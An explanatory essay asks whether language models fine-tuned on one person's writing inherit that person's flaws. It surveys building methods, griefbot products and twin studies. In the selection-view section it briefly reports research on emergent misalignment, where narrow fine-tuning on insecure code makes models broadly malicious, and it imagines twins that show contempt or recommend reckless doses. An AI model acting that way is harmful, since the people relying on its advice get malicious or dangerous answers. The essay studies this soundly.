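# Do Models Fine-Tuned on One Person's Writing Inherit That Person's Flaws?

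## How a model is fitted to one person, and what inheriting a flaw means

A digital twin of a person is a language model set up to answer as that person would. Builders work from what that person (the source person) has written or said: emails, chat messages, diaries, essays, interviews. When the source person has died and friends or relatives use the twin, it is usually called a griefbot or deadbot. The collected writing, or personal corpus, contains the person's knowledge and turns of phrase, along with misspellings, grudges, bad arguments and whatever the person wrote in their worst months. The question is whether a model fitted to that writing takes on the flaws as well as the style.

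*Making of #IAN* (2021) describes an early attempt by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, to fit a model to a decade of his own text during a two-week vacation. He gathered about 50 MB from email, WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and his note-taking program, and used it to fine-tune GPT-J, a free model from the research collective EleutherAI. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. The fine-tuned model continued whatever he typed in roughly his own style. It brought up effective altruism, a frequent interest of his that a model trained only on random internet text would have been unlikely to mention. On political polarisation, it produced a string of half-connected thoughts, much like his unedited notes. When asked for the capital of Spain, it responded with a series of further questions. Given "The capital of Spain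 is", it produced Seville first and Madrid only on a second try.

Four years later, in *Making of IAN v2* (2025), Kirchner called the old model "even more chaotic than I am". It is hard to tell how much of that chaos the model inherited from him. Some may have come from his notes, which he described as disorganised, but GPT-J was a small model by today's standards and would have rambled no matter whose notes it was fine-tuned on.

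### Three ways to build a twin

The cheapest method is prompting. The builder writes a description of the person, perhaps with samples of their writing, and puts it ahead of the conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Much academic work on digital twins uses this method. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave a model persona information about a real participant, in one condition only demographic facts, and told it to write as that person. Prompting can also produce poor results. Kirchner had an AI tool write a guide to his style for the model to follow, and he later called the outcome "very underwhelming": the model made a lot of embarrassing jokes and seemed noticeably less intelligent.

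Retrieval adds a search step. For each question a program looks up relevant passages in the personal corpus and pastes them into the prompt, again with no change to the weights. Kirchner's second version works roughly this way. It is Anthropic's Claude, running in the folder that holds his notes, with a standing instruction to be "IAN v2" and the ability to search and edit the files. He judges it better than the 2021 model in every way that matters, partly because it can cite the note a claim came from. (An earlier attempt to revive the first IAN with retrieval had failed.)

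Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model needs no sample of the person's writing in its prompt. In *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, Willison (2023) reports that Ross Lazerowitz paid $83.20 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his messages from the workplace chat program Slack. When he prompted it to write a 500-word blog post, it generated the reply "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning".

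Developer guidance that Willison quotes in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”* recommends fine-tuning for specialised tasks or styles but warns that it is less reliable for recalling facts. It compares putting text in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes. A builder can combine the two methods, fine-tuning for the person's voice and retrieving biographical facts.

### What the training rewards

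A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this sum over the training text as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token the person wrote at position t. If the model gives that token a probability of 1, the position adds nothing to the sum; if it gives a probability of 0.01, the position adds about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the person's text more probable under the model.

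Suppose someone types "definately" nine times out of ten and "definitely" the tenth, and treat the spelling as a single choice. A model that gives the misspelling a probability of only 0.01 has an average loss of about 4.15 each time the word comes up. A model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33, which is the lowest possible. Minimising the loss therefore means reproducing the error at the same rate as the person. The same arithmetic applies to a good idea, an ethnic slur or a forecast of ruin, because no term in the formula measures whether the text is true, kind or well reasoned.

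A sign-off that closes four thousand emails counts for far more in training than an opinion the person voiced twice. The model also cannot inherit anything the text leaves out. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on transcripts of a person's conversations. Plain transcripts lose the timing of speech, so the researchers added special markers for rhythm so that the model could learn it.

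A model trained on whole chat threads, rather than on one speaker's turns, also learns the habits of that person's friends. One person also writes in several registers. In *Longitudinal Persona Modeling*, Shashidhar fine-tuned a model on about five years of his emails, texts, posts and chats and found that it had trouble matching the right version of him to a close friend or a professional contact.

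The formula covers only text like the corpus. How the model will answer a question the person never discussed depends on how the learned changes generalise, which only experiments can show.

### LoRA

Most amateurs, and many researchers, no longer adjust all the weights. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big matrices that multiply whatever passes through them. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so that the model computes with

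W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width (the rank) of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The product BA is as large as W but can only alter the output along eight directions, which is the price of the saving. B normally starts out as all zeros, so that training begins from exactly the starting model, the general model before anyone adapted it.

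The saving has made personal fine-tuning affordable for individuals. In 2021 Kirchner depended on hardware donated by Google, and he gave up his model partly because it became too expensive to run once the grant ended. *Making PaulGPT* describes a LoRA run on Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma model that took about 15 minutes and cost 65 cents. In *I fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on my blog*, Nottingham used a rented training service to fine-tune a model ten times that size on her posts. She plans to build a tool that would make a fine-tuned model from any blog's address.

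LoRA has a side benefit for anyone studying inheritance. Take BA away and the starting model is back, unchanged, ready for comparison.

### What griefbots and commercial twins actually use

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces griefbots to 2016, when Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Around the same time, the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve the stories of his terminally ill father, which grew into the company HereAfter AI. In 2021 Microsoft obtained a patent on a chatbot modelled on a specific person, and the website Project December made headlines after Joshua Barbeau used it to talk to a simulation of his late fiancée. OpenAI then temporarily cut off the site's access to GPT-3, the model it ran on, citing worries about bots that mimic real people without consent.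 By 2024 Chinese startups were selling simple moving, speaking avatars of the dead for as little as ¥20 (about $3). In 2025 an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, made by his family after he was murdered, gave a victim impact statement in an Arizona court.

From what the makers have said about how their products work, little of this history involves fine-tuning a language model on a personal corpus. The table draws on *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (Grieshaber and Hadero, 2024); HereAfter's closure announcement, *It's time for us to say goodbye*; and *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), an interview study of 26 griefbot users in China. Seventeen of the 26 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

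| Service | What it takes in | How it answers | Language model's weights fitted to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryFile | Video interviews | Picks the most relevant recorded clip | No |
| HereAfter | Audio stories and photos | Plays the person's own recordings | No |
| Project December | A questionnaire on facts and traits | A general model improvises the character | No sign of it |
| Doubao, used as a griefbot | Memories and phrases that the mourner types in | A general chatbot, which the mourner corrects as they go | No |
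| Eternos | 300 spoken phrases, plus answers about life and views | An in-house model together with models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral | Unclear; the voice is fitted |

Jason Rohrer, who made Project December, said of the model in an interview with CodeNewbie that "all it does is complete text". The character comes from the text the model is given to complete. Eternos comes closest to training on the individual, but the training it has disclosed concerns the voice. Its first client, Michael Bommer, got a voicebot that resembled him but left out the "hmms", "ehs" and mid-sentence pauses of his real speech.

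The word "trained" does little to show which method a product uses. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines generative ghosts as AI systems "trained on data of the dead", but the ghosts its 16 participants met were GPT-4 with a prompt built from what each participant had said about the deceased. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Sarah Kessler reported that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, "trained" an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages. That could describe any of the three methods. Knowing what data a product uses doesn't identify the method either. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) reports that startups draw on emails, which could go into a prompt, a search index or a training run.

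Findings about how fine-tuning changes a model's weights therefore can't be applied, without further evidence, to a commercial griefbot whose weights never change. A prompted griefbot may also lack a flaw simply because the person typing didn't mention it. One of Li and Lan's interviewees, for example, gave the chatbot warm memories of her grandmother but left out anything she thought of as family shame.

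### Three kinds of flaw

"Flaw" covers different kinds of things that need different tests. One kind is a quirk, a harmless or mildly faulty habit of expression, such as typing "definately" or ending every message with "onwards!". One can find a quirk by counting words.

A bias is a systematic lean in judgement, whether a prejudice, a political slant or a recurrent error of reasoning. For example, a manager might mark down job applicants from provincial universities but always give some other reason. One could detect this bias only by comparing many assessments, or by submitting the same application twice with the university changed. A model fine-tuned on the manager's writing would need to be tested the same way.

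A distress pattern is a recurring way of expressing or interpreting things that is typical of depression, anxiety or similar states. A standard example is catastrophising, or leaping from a small setback to the worst possible outcome, such as concluding that a friendship is over because the friend has not answered since noon. A model might learn the expression without the interpretation, or the interpretation without the expression. If it picks up "everything is ruined" as a catchphrase but gives level-headed advice, it has copied a distressed person's quirk but not the distress pattern. If it drops the dramatic wording but still expects the worst of every delay, the flaw would be harder to notice and would probably matter more.

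### When a flaw counts as inherited

A model has inherited a flaw if it shows the flaw because the source person had it, and would not show it if trained on the writing of a comparable person without the flaw. This claim is causal, so establishing it requires comparisons, and a resemblance between the model and the person is not enough.

Ines is an invented novelist who catastrophises. She leaves eight years of diaries and emails, and someone fine-tunes a model on them. A tester then describes to the model a hundred everyday situations that don't appear in her papers, such as a late reply from an editor or a strange noise in the car, and counts how often it predicts disaster. In this example, where all the figures are made up, it does so 40 times.

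The obvious check is to give the starting model the same hundred situations. If it predicts disaster 38 times, the gloom was there before the model was fine-tuned on Ines's writing. If it does so 5 times, something in the fine-tuning made the difference. Kirchner never ran this check on his model's chaos. In research on digital twins, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses a related safeguard, testing whether a twin's questionnaire answers fit the individual better than the model's default expectations and the population average do. It warns that a low average error does not by itself show individualised behaviour. Most people are fairly close to the average, so a twin that reflects nothing about its source person can still score well.

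Next, the tester leaves the starting model's weights alone and puts Ines's writing in the prompt. Suppose this version predicts disaster 30 times. Then a model can show most of the effect just from having her pages in the prompt, and the change of weights accounts for only the last ten predictions. This comparison tests whether fine-tuning was needed to pass on the flaw, not whether the flaw came from Ines. The need for fine-tuning matters in practice because a builder can delete a passage from a prompt in seconds but cannot do the same to a set of weights. The comparison is fair only if both versions get the same text, and eight years of diaries may not fit in a prompt.

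The most demanding comparison needs a second person. Tomas is also a novelist, of the same age and language, and has left the same amount and kinds of writing, but he takes setbacks calmly. The tester fine-tunes the same starting model on his papers with the same settings. If Tomas's twin predicts disaster 35 times, Ines's outlook explains very little. People may write in their diaries mostly when things go wrong, so that training on any diary makes a model gloomier, or fine-tuning on any private writing may weaken the cheerful helpfulness that the developer trained into the model. If his twin predicts disaster 8 times, those explanations fail, and the remaining 32 cases trace back to something that distinguishes Ines from Tomas.

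The catastrophising need not be the cause, since two people differ in many ways. Comparing Ines with several matched writers would be better than comparing her with one. A tester could also rewrite only the catastrophising passages in her papers and train again, which would fit the definition more closely than a comparison with anyone else. Even then, her twin would have inherited a flaw found in her papers, which may not have been a flaw in Ines herself if, for example, she despaired in her diary but was good company at dinner.

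Lazerowitz's Slack model shows why the comparison with a matched person matters. Plain GPT-3.5 would have written the blog post, so the promise to start in the morning came from the fine-tuning. But a model fitted to a colleague's messages would quite likely have made the same promise, because people on Slack often put things off until tomorrow.

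## Three answers to the question

Researchers and builders disagree about what such comparisons would find. Some expect a model that predicts a person's writing well to have captured the person's judgement and temperament, including their faults (the emulation view). Others expect it to pick up the person's voice but otherwise remain the general model it started as (the surface view). Research on how fine-tuning changes a model's character suggests that training on someone's text may instead pull the model towards a type of character it could already produce, which may have faults the person never had (the selection view).

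### The flaws come too

Suppose a model has fully learned a manager's prose style and must predict the next word after "I've read the application, and I think we should". Whether that word is "interview" or "pass" depends on what the manager thinks of the applicant, which can't be predicted from style alone. Over thousands of such sentences, a model that has learned the manager's habit of marking down applicants from provincial universities will have a lower loss than one that has learned only the phrasing, so training favours the habit. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the general point that to continue a discussion on a web forum, a model has to simulate the participants' goals and personality traits as well as their writing styles.

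*Guardian Angels* (2025), by Gwern Branwen, proposes a digital twin, called a guardian angel, that would work for one user, the principal. It would train on the principal's emails, chat logs and past sessions, continue training as new text arrived, and ask the principal when it was unsure. Branwen wants one partly for protection against fraud. His great-aunt had deliberately left her voicemail full because of phone scams and screened everything through her daughter, and he expects AI-written fraud to put him in her position within a few years. He also wants to use the twin to publish one to three worthwhile essays a day, about a hundred times his present rate.

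A twin with only the principal's voice would be useless for either job, since both consist of deciding what deserves attention. Branwen therefore objects to sanitizing the twin. He says it must be able to be "profane, heretical, weird, or rude" wherever the principal would be, and that the emulation fails wherever a developer has softened it to protect a brand. He adds that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem.

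Branwen doesn't think a prompt can produce such a twin. Chatbots go through post-training, in which developers use human ratings and other feedback to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Branwen says this fixes one personality so firmly that the model imitates anyone else poorly. He judges that GPT-3 in 2020 captured "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the later model is far more capable and has millions more words of his to draw on. Adding long writing samples to the prompt doesn't help enough, he argues, because a model uses a prompt mainly to locate the nearest problem it has already learned to solve. If training never covered anything close to this person, 100,000 tokens of their prose won't make up for it. And because the model's weights are frozen, an hour of corrections doesn't change it permanently. His evidence is largely his own frustration with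 chatbots. That carries some weight because he has been trying to get language models to write like him since GPT-2, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

Branwen thinks training a model on each person would not require an enormous archive. Fully describing a human mind would take a vast amount of information, but most of it is common to everyone. The information that distinguishes one person's personality and moral values might take up only kilobits if encoded well. A kilobit is 125 bytes, or about twenty words of plain text. A model that already has a detailed picture of people in general would need to learn only how a particular person differs from it, and a few searching questions might reveal more of those differences than years of routine email.

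If Branwen is right about compactness, common faults should transfer more easily than peculiar ones, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself. A short temper should take little information to convey because it is a high value on a scale shared by everyone, while a grudge against one brother-in-law is on no such scale and needs information of its own. The claim is also in tension with his dismissal of prompting, since any prompt could hold a few kilobits many times over. He would have to answer that post-training, rather than lack of space, stops the chatbot from acting on the description.

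Branwen concedes that fine-tuning has its own gaps. A model tends to memorise each passage in one form, and when a question doesn't match that form, it answers as the starting model would have. He proposes enlarging the corpus with paraphrases, the principal's answers to probing questions, and a model's commentary on what each remark meant. The commentary carries a risk because it puts the starting model's reading of the person into the training data beside the person's own words. He planned a prototype for the summer of 2026, the "Gwern Branwen Transformer", fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and forum comments. The essay reports no results from it, and he rates his confidence in the whole proposal as "possible".

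### Can a twin be faithful and better?

Branwen writes that a good guardian angel should draw the reaction "that is what I would have said—but better" from its principal. Some improvements don't reduce fidelity, because they add work while still following the principal's taste. For example, Branwen mentions a writing exercise on reinforcement learning for children that he could define but lacked the patience to carry out, and a chatbot could do it for him. Checking more sources and fixing typos are improvements of the same sort.

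Improving on someone's judgement is harder, because "better" then needs a standard. A twin might be asked to assess job applicants as the biased manager would, but better. If the standard is fairness as outsiders see it, the twin takes on someone else's values, which the proposal's principle of "mental sovereignty" rules out. If the standard is the manager's approval, the manager will approve the biased rejections, because they seem to the manager like good judgement. Training on approval would remove the faults that people see and dislike in themselves, but not their blind spots. A guardian angel might well have fewer flaws than its principal, but the remaining flaws would be the ones the principal was least able to notice.

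The measures that Branwen proposes also conflict. One is perplexity, a rescaled form of the average training loss per token, so a twin that wrote better than its principal would score worse. Another is the share of outputs that the principal endorses, and the better writer may score higher on it. A builder could combine the two by training for accurate prediction and then choosing, among the likely outputs, those the principal would endorse on reflection. Emulation and improvement are compatible in that limited sense, but the result resembles the principal's idea of themselves more than it resembles the principal.

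Branwen also argues that the twin is trustworthy because it shares its principal's goals and is by definition on the principal's side. That doesn't follow if the principal has certain flaws. An envious writer would be a poor assistant to a rival with the same ideas and readers, and so would an accurate emulation of that writer.

### Only the surface comes

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of American survey participants by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into GPT-4.1's prompt. They explain the results in Bayesian terms. The starting model's prior is the range of answers it would give without any information about the person. The personal information shifts that range too little, so the answers stay "shrunk" towards the starting model.

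A simple version of the arithmetic, which is an illustration and not the researchers' own formula, is

twin's answer = w × person's answer + (1 − w) × default answer

where w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the personal information counts. Take a man who rates his distrust of strangers at 7 out of 7, a default answer of 3, and a w of 0.25. His twin answers 4. A woman who rates hers at 4 gets a twin that answers 3.25. He has lost three points of distrust and she has lost less than one. Shrinkage takes most from the people who are furthest from the default, and they are the people whose flaws stand out.

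Peng and colleagues suspect that the starting model's defaults caused two distortions they found in the twins, ideological leanings and excessive rationality. They suggest thinking of the twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans". Such a twin knows about things its source person doesn't, such as surcharges in shops, and may trust technology more than the person does. Where the twins did depart from the default, they relied heavily on what the model associates with people of that age, education and politics. A twin's flaws would then come mostly from the starting model or from a stereotype.

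Branwen, who holds that prompted twins can't work, would expect these results. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the whole panel's survey data, and it did not beat their best prompted version. They did not fine-tune a model on years of one person's prose, so the study doesn't test the strongest form of the emulation view.

In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object to the word "twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as a turbine, that is continually updated with sensor data. By that standard, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin, but a static three-dimensional model of the car isn't, however precise it is. Most personal language models are static too. Their weights stay fixed while the person changes, which raises the question of which version of the person the model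 should reflect. If Ines, the invented novelist who catastrophises, was desperate at thirty and steady at forty, a model fitted to all her papers may not match her at either age.

Annoni and colleagues then ask what "twin" could mean for a person. A behaviourist reading requires only that the outputs resemble the person's so closely that people who know the person can't reliably tell them apart. A representational reading also requires access to the facts and memories that shaped the person, and the coherence of a single agent at work, at home and among friends. A phenomenal reading adds conscious experience like the person's own. They conclude that current systems meet none of these standards. As evidence that systems fall short of even the weakest, they cite a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could largely distinguish its answers from his.

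Their most useful example for the question of flaws concerns another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who loved photography. A model of Parfit might correctly answer that he enjoyed taking photographs, but base this only on how many people of his background do. Parfit's own history, such as his trips to photograph Venice, would have played no part in the answer. Similarly, a twin of an elderly farmer might disparage immigrants because the starting model associates such remarks with elderly farmers. Even if this farmer did make them, the twin hasn't inherited his prejudice, because a twin of his tolerant neighbour, also an elderly farmer, would produce the same remarks and slander the neighbour.

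The critique is a stronger argument against the word "twin" than against the claim that models inherit a person's flaws. A model doesn't need consciousness to carry a bias, and it could reproduce all of a person's prejudices even if experts could tell its prose was artificial. Annoni and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way for a model to learn someone's tone, style and preferences, and preferences go beyond surface style. They also worry that the label does harm, for instance if relatives of an incapacitated patient defer to the "twin" over their own knowledge of what the patient wanted. That worry is about how people will react, and they call for studies of how users respond to different labels.

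Another answer compares the model to an actor playing a role. Some evidence from inside the models supports the view that fine-tuning changes mainly outward behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a character can produce fluent behaviour in that character with surprisingly little change in what the model internally treats as true. Similarly, an actor can play a bigot every night without becoming one. But the audience still hears the bigoted lines, and someone who asks a twin for advice can still get answers that reflect the person's flaws.

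### Training selects a character

The same paper found that some other kinds of fine-tuning do shift a model's internal treatment of truth, and broadly. The selection view offers an account of why. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that a language model learns during its original training to produce a huge range of characters, drawn from real people, fiction and everything else in the text. Later training on a response y to an input x shifts the model according to the answer to one question: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The idea resembles Bayes' rule:

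P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character)

The weight on a character after training depends on its weight beforehand and on how likely that character was to produce the training text. When a character gains weight, its other traits are strengthened too. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained to use archaic bird names that then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. They also cite emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of faulty examples, such as insecure code, leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training strengthens malice in general.

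Suppose a surgeon sends colleagues curt, sarcastic messages but is gentle with frightened patients, in conversations that nobody records. Suppose also that among the curt, sarcastic writers in the starting model's training text, three despise weakness for every one who is merely busy, and that both types would be equally likely to write the surgeon's messages. The messages then don't help distinguish the types, so the odds that their writer despises weakness stay at three to one. A twin trained on them may well respond to a frightened person with contempt. Fine-tuning caused that response, so a comparison with the starting model would show a real change, but the contempt came from other people who write like the surgeon.

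The selection view and the emulation view both assume that predicting text involves modelling whoever wrote it. With enough of the right text, selection could rule out every character except one very like the source person, and the two views would agree. They differ over whether the model can produce a character that close to the person, and whether a real personal corpus contains the passages needed to distinguish that character from the others.

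Some support comes from experiments that found the relevant structure in models before any narrow fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment to directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm and manipulation. Harmful fine-tuning amplifies these directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a shared set of such directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour in one 14-billion-parameter model, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), traits such as excessive agreement, when trained in one field of advice, also appeared in others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent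 Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation for some of these findings, that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, a new flaw could come from that damage as well as from a shift to a worse character.

Marks and colleagues are writing about AI assistants and say they are unsure how complete their account is even there, so applying the selection view to personal twins is a further step. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages that strongly activated the harmful directions didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same material did. A diary is human writing with no instructions or responses, so it may select a character only weakly. Chat logs arranged as message and reply are also human writing,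 but they have a question-and-answer structure. They could be risky if that structure causes the effect, but may be fairly safe if machine phrasing causes it.

The framing of the training examples might also limit the damage. Marks and colleagues note that training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly harmful if the prompts openly ask for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. A model trained on Ines's pages under the instruction "write as Ines" might show her gloom only when writing as her, while a model trained on the same pages as its own replies might show it elsewhere too.

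### Where the views part

The biased manager and Ines show what each view predicts.

| Point at issue | Emulation view | Surface view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does judgement transfer? | The manager's twin marks down new applicants from provincial universities about as much as the manager would | It rates applicants as the starting model would, in the manager's phrases | It rates applicants as a typical snob would, and may penalise accents that the manager never minded |
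| Do extremes survive? | Yes, at roughly their original strength | They shrink towards the default | They move to the nearest familiar type, which may be milder or worse than the person |
| Does distress transfer? | Ines's twin expects disaster in situations she never wrote about | It writes "everything is ruined" and then gives sensible advice | It resembles a typical depressed narrator, with symptoms Ines never had |
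| Do effects spread to unrelated subjects? | Only where the person would have shown them | No | Yes, even to tasks that have nothing to do with the corpus |

One result can fit more than one column. If the manager's twin marks down provincial applicants, a tester still has to check whether it also shows snobbish prejudices the manager lacks before choosing between emulation and selection. A twin with flattened opinions fits the surface view, but Branwen could attribute the flattening to too little text, or to a model that was prompted rather than fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on more and better-chosen text would help to decide. The person's extremes should return if the emulation view is right, whereas on the surface view the twin should match the person's voice better but keep roughly the same opinions as before. The answer may also differ from flaw to flaw, so that a twin reproduces a person's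 typos at the right rate but loses their prejudice.

Testing the model on unrelated subjects could best distinguish these views, provided someone knows how the person behaved there. Suppose Ines assumed the worst when replies were late but was careful with medicines, and a model fine-tuned on her writing starts recommending reckless doses. The recklessness can't have come from her, and learning only her phrasing wouldn't explain it either. A tester would then have to work out whether the training had selected a more reckless character or damaged the model.

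## Does fine-tuning copy a person's judgement or only their way of writing?

The closest thing to a direct test is to ask people who know someone to tell that person's words from a model's. This is a good measure of fidelity because an old friend has seen sides of the person that no questionnaire covers. But it measures flaws only indirectly, because judges can catch only the differences they look for. If no judge checks whether the model is as anxious as the person, the model can lack that anxiety without affecting the score. A fault that the model has and the person doesn't can go unnoticed in the same way.

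### Ten years of one volunteer's messages

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The archive held 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations, or about 1.16 million tokens of training text. The researchers used LoRA, with a rank of 4, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Adjusting all the weights had made the model much worse. They also tried ordinary retrieval and A-Mem, a memory system that organises past conversations into linked notes, neither of which involves fine-tuning. This gave them five versions of the twin: LoRA alone, retrieval alone, A-Mem alone, LoRA with retrieval, and LoRA with A-Mem.

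The volunteer and all five versions answered 60 questions. Half were small talk, such as "What news did you see recently?" The other half asked for opinions and preferences, for example whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading the news. For each question the judges saw the six answers in shuffled order and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The main score is the selection rate,

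SR(m) = C(m) / Σ C(m′)

where C(m) is the number of times the judges put source m first, and the sum runs over all six sources, including the volunteer. A judge who ranked at random would give each source a rate of about 17 percent.

Seven of the judges, none of them close relatives, had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. They ranked the volunteer's real answers first more often than those of any model, and the lead over the best version, memory plus LoRA, was unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.006). Five strangers did the same task with only a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics. They preferred the answers from the unmodified model with the memory system to the volunteer's own by a wide margin.

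The strangers could judge only whether an answer would suit somebody with that profile. Chatbots are good at writing clear, friendly, complete sentences, which suit almost anybody. The friends knew how the volunteer types, and they ranked the versions without fine-tuning lowest, including the one that had beaten the volunteer when strangers judged. So a twin may score well in a study that uses strangers as judges because it is typical. Derek Parfit's imaginary twin, which says he liked photography because people of his background often do, would easily pass such a test.

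The p-values are somewhat suspect because they come from one-sided tests that treat every comparison as independent, although all the friends' rankings came from seven people judging one volunteer. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the friends could tell the difference, but how large the difference would be for another person is unknown.

Guo and colleagues also varied how far back the archive went, this time scoring the twin by how many words and phrases its answers shared with the volunteer's. The scores rose as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, then levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers suggest that very old messages bring in outdated patterns. If so, a twin could keep a habit that the person dropped years ago.

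### Style from the weights, opinions from the archive

Among the friends, LoRA plus retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69 percent of pairwise comparisons and LoRA alone in 61 percent. LoRA alone also beat retrieval alone in 61 percent. Guo and colleagues split the results by type of question and found that fine-tuning helped mainly with small talk, where tone and brevity matter most, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinion questions.

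One example shows the pattern. Asked to choose between the opportunities of big cities and the slower pace of smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The version with only LoRA called it a tough choice, found something appealing in both, and asked the question back. It sounded like a friend but avoided the question as a chatbot would, which is what the surface view predicts. The version with only memory leaned towards big cities but said it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. The judges ranked the answer from memory plus LoRA best of the five. It shared the volunteer's preference but gave a different reason, that small cities were too slow to live in.

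Another example is less convincing. Asked about films, the LoRA version gave mysteries and science fiction as its preference, the retrieval version gave action and fantasy, naming *The Lord of the Rings*, and the combined version gave science fiction, like *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues use these answers to contrast style with grounded detail, but the answers also differ on what the volunteer likes to watch. A specific answer sounds more personal than a vague one even when it is wrong, and without the volunteer's own answer, readers can't tell which version is right.

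Retrieval works well for opinions that someone has put into words, but a person's judgement can follow patterns they have never stated. The biased manager has never written "I distrust provincial universities". With the settings used here, a search would return five passages from old assessments, and the model would have to spot a pattern that the manager's own colleagues may have missed. In principle, fine-tuning is better suited to this because it draws on every assessment. None of the 60 questions tested for unstated patterns like this one.

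The study also doesn't rule out that heavier fine-tuning would copy a person's opinions too. Its fine-tuning was light, with a rank of 4 on a seven-billion-weight model, applied to only two types of matrix for two passes through the data. Branwen, who expects a well-made twin to think like the person it imitates, could fairly object that this one was trained too lightly to test that expectation.

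An older experiment used text with far more opinion in it. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, collected four model answers to each question without selecting for quality, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on his work were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Some of the model's answers matched Dennett's style but contradicted his views.

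The model's failure to reproduce Dennett's positions is striking because a philosopher spends a career stating and defending the same positions. If fine-tuning on plain text carried opinions easily, it should have done so here. But the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 in March 2022, and it was poor at following arguments of any sort. It may have garbled Dennett's positions for that reason, in which case a current model trained on the same books might do much better.

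### Twelve people in live conversation

Most of these problems of scale are smaller in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), which covered 12 source people and 114 judges who knew them. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then decided which it was and rated how human the partner seemed from 1 to 7. Some chats started from general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from personal ones, such as a favourite holiday.

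The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on each person's messages. The full datasets averaged 13,000 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the reply the person sent. For comparison, the researchers prompted larger commercial models with a hand-picked sample of the person's chat. These models, and some of the fine-tuned ones, also had a memory module that summarised years of messages and looked up the relevant parts.

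| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

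The judges accepted the real person only 71 percent of the time, so that is the practical ceiling. The small fine-tuned model did well against that ceiling, and it matched the best prompted model even with only 500 training examples. Memory raised the ratings on personal topics but not on general ones, which is roughly the same split that Guo and colleagues found. All these models are old by now, so the scores are a poor guide to what a twin built today could do, but the contrast between methods is more likely to last.

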